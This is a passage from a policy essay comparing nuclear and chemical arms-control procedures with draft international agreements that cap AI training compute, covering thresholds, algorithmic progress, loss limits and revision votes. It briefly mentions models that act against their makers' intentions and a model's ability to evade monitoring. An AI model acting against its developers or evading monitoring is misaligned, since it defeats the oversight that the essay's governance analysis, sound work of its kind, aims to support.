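Russia already accepts the principle of human control, at least in its own words. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements supporting it from all five nuclear-weapon states, including one in Russia's national report to this same conference. Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question as a bargaining chip, but Russia's earlier statements suggest a simpler motive, which is to avoid a standard that other governments could hold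 it to. In 2024 it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. An agreed text would set such a standard, whereas a government that describes its own practice can choose the words and change them later.

The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it (Elbahtimy, *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference of the Treaty*). Supporters could pass it by a vote even though these were four of the five governments whose weapons it mainly concerned.

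These proposals dealt with who decides to use a nuclear weapon. A state could have accepted the strongest of them and still trained AI models of any size, so we cannot infer from the conference whether governments would accept a compute threshold. It does show that consensus can be difficult even when new technology poses little threat to a government's interests, since Russia would not join the others in endorsing something it said it was already doing.

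### What voting would change

The custom of consensus, the regional conflicts and the quarrel over disarmament all contributed to these failures. If the parties had used their two-thirds rule, the 2022 final document would almost certainly have passed over Russia's objection, and the 2015 text would probably have passed too. The 2026 text is harder to judge because no delegation had to declare its position on it.

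The parties could also relax the custom without voting. Potter and Bidgood describe suggestions by Robert Einhorn, a former American official, for documents that record disagreement, either by stating that "some believe" one thing and "others believe" another or by listing agreed and disputed recommendations separately. The 1985 conference got past a dispute about nuclear testing in much this way. Such a document might have survived the quarrel over Iran. It would be less useful for reinterpreting the treaty, because recording two opinions doesn't settle which one the parties accept.

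No procedure would end regional conflicts, but they would no longer stop work on everything else. Goodman argues that review conferences should not focus on them. This would have helped in 2022 and 2026, but the Middle East is a harder case. Arab states accepted the treaty's indefinite extension partly because of the 1995 resolution, and they would see removing the issue from the agenda as another broken promise.

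The dispute over disarmament would also continue, and voting could make it worse. In 2017, governments that had lost patience with the NPT negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. They adopted it at the United Nations with 122 votes in favour, and by May 2026 it had 99 parties. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty has not bound anyone to give up a warhead. Likewise, if two thirds of the NPT's parties voted to make the Additional Protocol the standard for inspections, Brazil, which has no nuclear weapons, could still refuse to sign it.

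## Setting the limit on training runs

The NPT's parties have argued about most of the treaty, but hardly ever about whether a particular object was a nuclear weapon. The drafters of an AI agreement would have the harder task of defining which training runs are dangerous. Researchers have so far proposed thresholds that differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

### Four drafts and their numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them, all from 2025, give numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

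| Draft | Total FLOP: banned above | Total FLOP: regulated above | FLOP per second: banned above | FLOP per second: regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | No limit | About 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
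| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

"Regulated" means monitored in the Scher draft and licensed in the Miotti and Aguirre drafts. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

The limits on speed restrict how fast anyone could exceed the limits on total computation. Hardware running continuously would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the banned total of 10^27 at Miotti's maximum speed, and about four months at Aguirre's.

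Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the size of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the figure, so their ban would have stopped companies from training models as large as some they had already built. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have left the largest developers room to grow. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists, since it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

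### How long a banned run would take

Sixteen H100s at full use perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 50% use the same two runs would take two weeks and four years.

Scher and colleagues also arrive at one week and two years, but they assume 50% use. The difference comes from the number format. An H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, and they assume the 8-bit format. A treaty therefore has to specify how to count operations. Their draft uses either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise numbers.

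The next table gives times for 16-bit work at 50% use.

| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 weeks | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 1 million H100s | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 23 days |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach that number by accident. The bottom row shows roughly what the largest companies can now do. A forum discussion, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, forecast that single companies would have one-gigawatt data-centre campuses in 2026, such as OpenAI's at Abilene in Texas. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt would supply about a million of them, or newer chips with more total computing power.

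Leading developers have not published totals for their largest runs of 2026. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the Scher limit and half of the Miotti and Aguirre limits. A gigawatt campus used for a single 100-day run at 50% utilization would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any of the drafts would allow. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run has taken place, so a limit that looked generous in 2025 may already be lower than their largest runs.

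### What the strictest draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. The definition explicitly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and the program rewards success) and large automated searches for better settings. Without such a definition, it would be unclear whether an agreement on "training" covered post-training.

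Developers could carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For anything larger, a state would have to report the run in advance and hand over the code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. In the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, which has the same thresholds, 30 days without a reply count as approval, although the agency can extend that period repeatedly. A backlog of reviews may therefore let runs through under that version, whereas it would stop research under the first.

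The technical body could permit runs above 10^24 that aren't aimed at general intelligence, such as training a model only to drive cars or read medical scans. This exception is sensible, but the body would then have to judge the purpose of a run, which a numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training mainly covers models that already exist. Developers have released the weights of many large models, and no one can recall them. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to prevent people from heavily modifying these models, so their draft counts any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training. The definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Eleven runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP each would together exceed the post-training limit, though each would be too small to report. A drafter could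 fix this by counting all the training a model has ever received.

The draft would also restrict research. States would have to control or prohibit work on:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading a run across many places to escape monitoring
- better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them

They could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

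The NPT has no comparable rule, since it does not mention weapons design, but national laws have gone further. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Scher and colleagues note that it remains unresolved whether this rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its best-known case, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, in 1979. A ban on publishing ways to train a chatbot more cheaply would presumably meet a stronger challenge, since the research has so many ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but include it because a limit on computation would not hold for long without it.

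### How a fixed number ages

Suppose that better methods make training three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a run of a given size achieves what a run 3^*t* times larger would have achieved at the start:

equivalent size = actual FLOP × 3^*t*

After two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what took 9 × 10^24 before. To keep the same ceiling on capability, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23. If they left it unchanged, then after a little over four years a developer could match what 10^24 FLOP originally achieved with a run of 10^22, too small to report under the Scher draft. Over the nearly eleven years that the physical protection amendment took to enter into force, the compute needed for the same capability would fall by a factor of about 150,000. The rate may not hold steady for that long, but even a much slower one would far outpace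 an NPT-style amendment.

A factor of three a year is near the middle of the published estimates. An online essay revised in February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three of them. In the first, the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The second, based on prices for open models, is about 3. The third, about 4, is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

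A controlled experiment gives a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, which is a little under a doubling each year.

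These training runs were 100,000 times smaller than the Scher limit, so the result may understate progress at the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. If so, a ban at 10^27 would become outdated sooner than one at 10^24. Given the importance of data, research restrictions that covered only algorithms might miss most of the progress. Scher and colleagues anticipated this by including data selection and generation in their definition of training methods.

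Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress may come in bursts. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI could have lowered the loss by using more computation as well as better methods, so these rates do not directly measure how quickly a FLOP limit becomes outdated.

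The jump may also be temporary. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. That is plausible, and it would make seven times a poor forecast. But such a jump should still worry treaty drafters, because a limit that allows for the average rate of progress can fail in a single jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks another burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

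The parties could write into the treaty that the limit falls to a third of its level each year, but they would have to guess in advance how fast training will become more efficient. If efficiency doubled each year, the limit after five years would be about eight times stricter than they intended. If it quadrupled, the limit would be about four times too loose. A falling limit also makes cheating harder to detect, since smaller data centres become large enough to break it. The best argument for research restrictions is that, if they worked, the limit would not have to fall as fast.

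### Progress after pre-training

Much of the recent progress has come after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models improved greatly in that time, so nearly all the gain must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

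Other measures also point to a change in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Several changes came within those few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

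Post-training used to add little to the total computation, but this is no longer true of every model. In the forum discussion of time horizons, one contributor judged that Grok 4 used almost as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If that is right, an agreement that counted only pre-training would miss nearly half of such a run. Counting all the computation would solve that problem, but a developer could still make a large improvement with a small run, which is why Scher and colleagues set the post-training limit ten times lower. Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, whatever its size, so someone has to decide which modifications increase capability.

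A limit on training does not cover the computation a model uses when it answers. A user who lets an existing model think for longer, or runs many copies on one problem, can get better results without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting and similar techniques from their definition of training methods. They argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because an agreement would then also have to control how the model is used, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

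### Limits on what a model can do

Limiting capability directly seems better than limiting total FLOP, because FLOP totals become outdated and miss some improvements. A developer who found a more efficient method would reach the capability limit sooner but could not exceed it, and a huge run that produced a harmless weather model would not need an exception. Researchers often define the goal this way. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" AI as controlling when developers produce models above a specified level of capability.

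Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit too, but did not propose one because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing a finished model may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, since someone could steal the weights or refuse to delete them. Their draft also provides for testing during a run, which helps, but works best if abilities appear gradually and the inspectors know what to look for.

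Tests also go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. A treaty that named a benchmark could therefore need revision sooner than one that named a FLOP total. The paper offers a partial solution, a statistical method that puts many benchmarks and models on one scale so that old and new tests remain comparable. The choice of tests still matters. For example, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised.

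A compromise is to limit loss, which developers can measure during pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared basis for safety standards. Developers would commit not to pass a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a limit on total FLOP, a loss limit does not loosen when someone finds a more efficient way to pre-train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) confirms that developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

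Kaplan, chief science officer at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, nevertheless sees serious drawbacks in using loss alone. Loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, Lorica reports, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. The same report says Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions.

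A perplexity limit could be easy to game. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears there. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep finding better methods while the limit holds, and to use them all at once if it is lifted. They still support a loss limit because a delay would be useful and the parties could improve the standard later.

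Loss and capability measures can also show different rates of progress. OpenAI's loss data broke from their earlier trend in 2026, while two capability indices did not. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is only a hypothesis so far. For negotiators in 2026, the choice of measure would have affected how urgent a limit seemed.

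Kaplan suggests tracking a combination of loss, the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is good advice for companies that set their own rules. It is harder to turn into a treaty, because each measure needs an agreed test and threshold, and a government that dislikes the result can dispute any of them.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable and having auditors check how it uses the rest. This would not require measuring models. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year before AI research by AI takes off, a delay they consider too short to be safe. The cap would not need lowering each time a better algorithm appeared, but it would not stop progress, and companies would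 have an incentive to label capability work as something else.

### Why a nuclear explosive was easier to define

The NPT could leave "nuclear explosive device" undefined because physics largely determines what counts as one. A bomb needs kilograms of suitable uranium or plutonium and releases far more energy than anything else its size. Designers have learned to use less material since 1945, but they cannot cut the amount to a third every year. New technology has mostly changed how countries obtain the material, so governments have had to revise their export lists but not the ban itself. Disputes over what the ban covers have been limited to marginal cases, such as laser fusion.

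Dangerous and harmless training runs use the same chips and the same arithmetic. They differ in the models they produce, and experts disagree about how dangerous a model is even after testing it. The Scher draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The NPT similarly removed arguments about purpose by banning all nuclear explosive devices, including those meant for digging canals.

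Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for using a number. The comparison supports their view that a numerical limit prevents disputes over wording. But a kiloton measures the explosion itself, so 150 kilotons is as powerful now as it was in 1974. With a limit in FLOP, which count the computation used to train a model, the same total produces a stronger model each year. The missile rules' threshold for payload and range is a closer parallel, because new technology changed its effect too. It came to cover drones that some governments wanted to sell, whereas an ageing FLOP limit would fail to cover models that the parties meant to ban.

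The NPT doesn't define "nuclear weapon", and that vagueness is therefore a poor model for an AI agreement. A ban on "dangerous training" would leave each government to judge its own companies, without physical evidence like a nuclear test's crater or fallout to prove it wrong. A numerical limit would be much easier to apply, but the parties would have to revise it far more often than governments have had to revise what counts as a nuclear weapon.

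## Choosing who may revise the limit, and by what vote

A limit set in FLOP needs frequent revision because training keeps getting more efficient, and an amendment procedure like the NPT's is far too slow for that. A common solution is for governments to ratify an agreement's purpose once and let a smaller body change its numbers without new ratification by every parliament. The parties still have to decide who sits on that body and whether any member has a veto.

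### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is one of the most detailed proposals. Article III would create an agency with a conference of all the parties, a 15-member executive council, and a technical staff under a Director-General. Five council seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, and each council member would have one vote.

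The Director-General proposes changes to definitions and methods, including the FLOP limits. The council has 24 hours to look for consensus and then votes, and a majority of the members present and voting is enough. That is eight votes if all 15 members vote. A meeting needs only ten members, so six votes could be enough if only ten attend.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the limits immediately. The same emergency power covers the size at which states must declare a chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

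Changing the purpose of an article, or the voting rules, requires a formal amendment under Article XIV. At least a third of the parties must support considering it, and a single negative vote defeats it. If the council recommends the amendment, states that stay silent for 90 days are counted as accepting it, but any state can still reject it. A treaty with 191 parties would have 191 vetoes, compared with the NPT's 34. This strictness is useful because a state that accepts majority voting on the numbers knows that nobody can later change the voting rules without its consent.

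The draft does not limit how far the council can move a number. A cut from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP would prohibit almost all serious training, and a government could reasonably call that a change of purpose.

The majorities are also inconsistent, because exempting one activity is harder than raising the limit for everyone. An exemption, such as one for training a medical model, takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes, while a general increase takes eight. Members who could not win an exemption could try to raise the general limit instead. Requiring ten votes for any increase would be safer.

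### Two vetoes, or no procedure at all

Scher and colleagues use much of the same text but a very different council. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve every decision. The Director-General could still make emergency changes for 30 days, subject to a veto by either country. The two countries could also amend the agreement itself. Other parties could send them recommendations but would have no vote.

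Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to modify when few states have to consent, and that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. Consensus does protect the numerical limit, but if the two countries disagree and leave the number unchanged, better training methods still loosen the limit in practice.

The council could later admit other powerful states, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, whose growth has likewise added vetoes over amendments to the NPT.

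An older draft treaty left the procedure for revising its limits to later negotiation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21. The parties would review the ban at least once a year in Geneva, and an international agency would adjust both numbers. But the parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency, much as the NPT's parties promised to negotiate on disarmament.

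Miotti's draft has no voting rule for the yearly meeting and no amendment clause. Under the general law of treaties, every party would have to consent to a change. The treaty would enter into force with only two ratifications, so its founders might reach unanimous agreement for a while, but each new member would make the limit harder to revise.

### Adding Novichok to a list of banned chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had separate procedures for changing its text and its lists since it took effect in 1997. To amend the text, a majority of all parties must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify. The amendment then binds all parties, including any that stayed away. According to the FAS commentary on the test ban treaty, which has a nearly identical clause, this avoids having some parties bound by an amendment and others not.

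The procedure for changing the lists of chemicals is much easier. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets a deadline for almost every step:

- The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal.
- The convention's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation.
- Every party then has 90 days to object. If the council recommended the change and nobody objects, it is approved.
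- An objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
- An approved change binds every party 180 days after formal notice, unless the council recommends or the conference sets a different period.

A state can therefore delay a change by itself but can't block it. If nobody objects, the whole process takes about a year.

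The parties first changed a list in this way after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed and the convention did not list. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals, according to the conference's decisions, printed in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. According to the Arms Control Association, it did so by consensus, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision.

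Russia objected in April, a few days before the deadline. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre) quotes the Russian foreign ministry calling the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Russia had proposed its own list, which the council voted down in February. CBW Events (2019) reports that Burundi objected to that rejection, so the Russian list went to the conference as well.

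The governments negotiated over the summer, Russia revised its list in September, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals. OPCW (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date on which the changes would take effect for every party. That was 600 days after the original proposal, and about eight months later than if nobody had objected. (Canada's treaty series has the changes in force for Canada only from February 2021.)

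Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia changed its position after the other parties accepted its additions. The risk of losing a vote probably helped, since a government that expects to lose has good reason to bargain beforehand. In June 2018 the parties had voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks.

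This precedent is encouraging but limited. The change was the first in 22 years to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, whereas a FLOP limit might need revising every year or two. Russia also gave up very little. The convention already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, and listing Novichok added duties to declare it and accept inspections. In the AI drafts, the FLOP limit largely determines what is prohibited, so changing it could stop a company's next product.

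The If Anyone Builds It draft takes its 90-day objection period from the chemical rule but applies it to amendments of the treaty's text. Under the chemical rule, an objection sends the proposed change to a vote. The AI draft omits that vote, so an objection blocks the amendment.

### Ozone cuts that needed no ratification

The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent because its parties changed numbers that mattered to large industries. The original 1987 agreement required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Article 2 lets the parties adjust the size and timing of cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and these adjustments bind every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

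In London in June 1990 the parties used both procedures. They used an adjustment to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and this bound every party from March 1991. They used an amendment to add other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. The amendment took effect in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. Later in 1992, another adjustment brought the CFC phase-out in rich countries forward to 1996.

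The delay can be much longer for a particular country. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

An AI agreement could use the same division. A council could quickly change the FLOP limit for training, while a new kind of limit, such as one on the computation models use to answer questions, would need an amendment. Governments would then know in advance which of their industries the council could affect.

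The ozone precedent is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, although Article 2 allows a vote as a last resort, so nobody knows how a large country would react to being outvoted. Second, companies were finding substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. A developer that has to train a smaller model has no equivalent substitute to sell.

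Changes made without ratification can also raise a problem in national law, because a legislature may not want to be bound by future decisions. The US Congress dealt with this for the Montreal Protocol on ozone by defining the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include later adjustments. An AI agreement would probably need a similar law, which Congress could repeal.

### The European Union's adjustable threshold

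The European Union already has an adjustable compute threshold. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

The same article requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which changes certain details of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament and the national governments have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Stopping the change takes a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority of the governments, which takes account of both the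 number of states and their populations, so none of the 27 governments can block it alone.

Parliament or the governments can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless either of them objects.

The EU procedure shows that governments will let another body move a FLOP threshold without a national veto, at least in favourable conditions. EU members already share a parliament and a court and have spent decades accepting majority decisions. The stakes are also lower than with a binding limit on training runs, because a company whose model passes the EU threshold faces more regulation but can still train it.

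### A tenfold cut under each rule

Suppose an AI agreement with 191 parties limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and most parties want to lower the limit to 10^23 because training has become more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut would be needed about every two years. The table shows what would happen to the proposed cut under the NPT's amendment rule, the chemical convention's rule for changing its lists, and the rules in the two AI drafts that have a council.

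| Rule | States that could block it alone | Smallest group that could block it | Time before the cut applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT amendment | 34 | 1 | About 2 to 11 years on nuclear precedents, if ever |
| Chemical list | None | 64 of 191 parties | About 1 year, or 20 months with an objection like Russia's |
| If Anyone Builds It | None | 6 of 15 council members | Immediate if urgent, then a vote within 30 days |
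| Scher and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Immediate if urgent, then agreement within 30 days |

The times for the NPT rule come from amendments that took effect, to the IAEA Statute and the physical protection convention. No single state could veto those amendments, so a change under the NPT rule could take longer than 11 years. A cut made under the NPT rule would bind only the states that ratified it, while the other three rules would bind every party. The figure of 64 for the chemical rule assumes that all 191 parties vote.

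Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, defeating an emergency cut to the limit would take eight votes if all 15 council members attended. But six members could defeat it by staying away, because the remaining nine would be too few to hold a meeting and the cut would lapse after 30 days. Letting an emergency change stand until the council votes to reverse it would close this loophole.

Delay also weakens the cut. Training would become about six times as efficient in the 600 days that the Novichok change took, so a tenfold cut would lower the effective limit by a factor of only 1.6 from its level on the day the cut was proposed. If nobody objected and the process took a year, the factor would be about 3.3. If an NPT-style amendment took two years, the factor would be only 1.1, and the cut would do little more than restore the original limit.

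The chemical procedure could therefore work for an AI limit, but it would need shorter deadlines. The easiest to shorten is the 180-day wait after approval, which Article XV allows the council or the conference to change. Companies need some notice, but a developer can cancel a planned training run faster than a chemical manufacturer can change its plant.

### Whether great powers would accept a majority

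These procedures save time mainly by removing vetoes, and powerful states may refuse to join for that reason. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, eight of the ten elected members could lower the limit even if all five permanent members voted no. The American government would have to let eight countries, possibly none with a major AI company, decide whether American companies could train their next models.

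When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the US government to attend every amendment conference and vote yes or no, which ensured that no amendment could take effect without American approval. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. This risk is especially high in AI policy, because governments may change their minds about the risks and benefits faster than in other fields.

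The vetoes of the IAEA's Board members protect advanced nuclear industries in much the same way. An AI agreement will almost certainly face the same obstacle, since neither the United States nor China is likely to sign one that lets others set the limit freely. But it could have far fewer vetoes. If each state with a veto were 95% likely to agree to a change and decided independently, two states would both agree about 90% of the time, while all 34 with vetoes under the NPT would agree about 17% of the time.

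The real odds for the United States and China would be lower, because they have more to lose from a cut than most members of the IAEA's Board have from a nuclear amendment. But two governments can negotiate directly, without worrying that a third country, such as Honduras, will delay the agreement to win an unrelated concession.

Weighted voting would give the powers more influence without a formal veto. Under the original Montreal Protocol, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties changed this in 1990 to require separate majorities among developing and developed countries.

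Neither version would suit AI very well. An agreement could weight votes by computing power, but China would then have little say. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, less than 6%. Alternatively, an agreement could require changes to win a majority of the leading AI states as well as a majority of all the parties. If the leading states were only the United States and China, a majority would mean both, so each would again have a veto.

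Objection periods can protect states in two ways. Under the chemical rule, an objection gives states time to negotiate before a vote. Some other treaties let an objector opt out. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, but Norway objected within the permitted period and still hunts whales commercially. An opt-out makes majority voting easier to accept, but it would be almost useless for an AI limit, because if the United States or China declined to be bound by a cut, the other would be unlikely to comply with it.

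Finke proposes an agreement that would end automatically after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed term may reassure governments that fear being trapped. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare for larger runs, and that the renewal would attract lobbying. A government that wanted the limit gone might also refuse to agree on anything. Finke suggests allowing a chosen group of parties to decide if unanimity looks unlikely.

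Regular reviews help less than they seem to, because how often the parties meet matters less than what happens to the limit when they fail to agree. Miotti's draft has a yearly conference and the other two drafts have one every three years, but all three would leave the limit unchanged if the parties could not agree. In an AI agreement, an unchanged limit favours whoever wants a looser one.

The parties could reverse this by writing a schedule of cuts into the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. The limit might fall to a third of its level each year unless the council, including both the United States and China, agreed to slow the cuts. A majority could be allowed to adjust the rate within a fixed range, for example between a half and a quarter. Each power would still have a veto, but only over relaxing the schedule or going outside the range, and it would know before ratifying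 how much the others could do without its consent. This would be harder to sign than an agreement with an ordinary veto, because disagreement would make the limit stricter, but it would be much more likely to keep up with the technology.

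## Checking compliance with a limit on training

A limit that falls every year is useful only if each party can tell whether the others are obeying it, even as smaller data centres become able to break it. Nuclear inspection is easier in one respect, because inspectors mostly account for a physical material that has to be kept somewhere.

### How the IAEA counts plutonium

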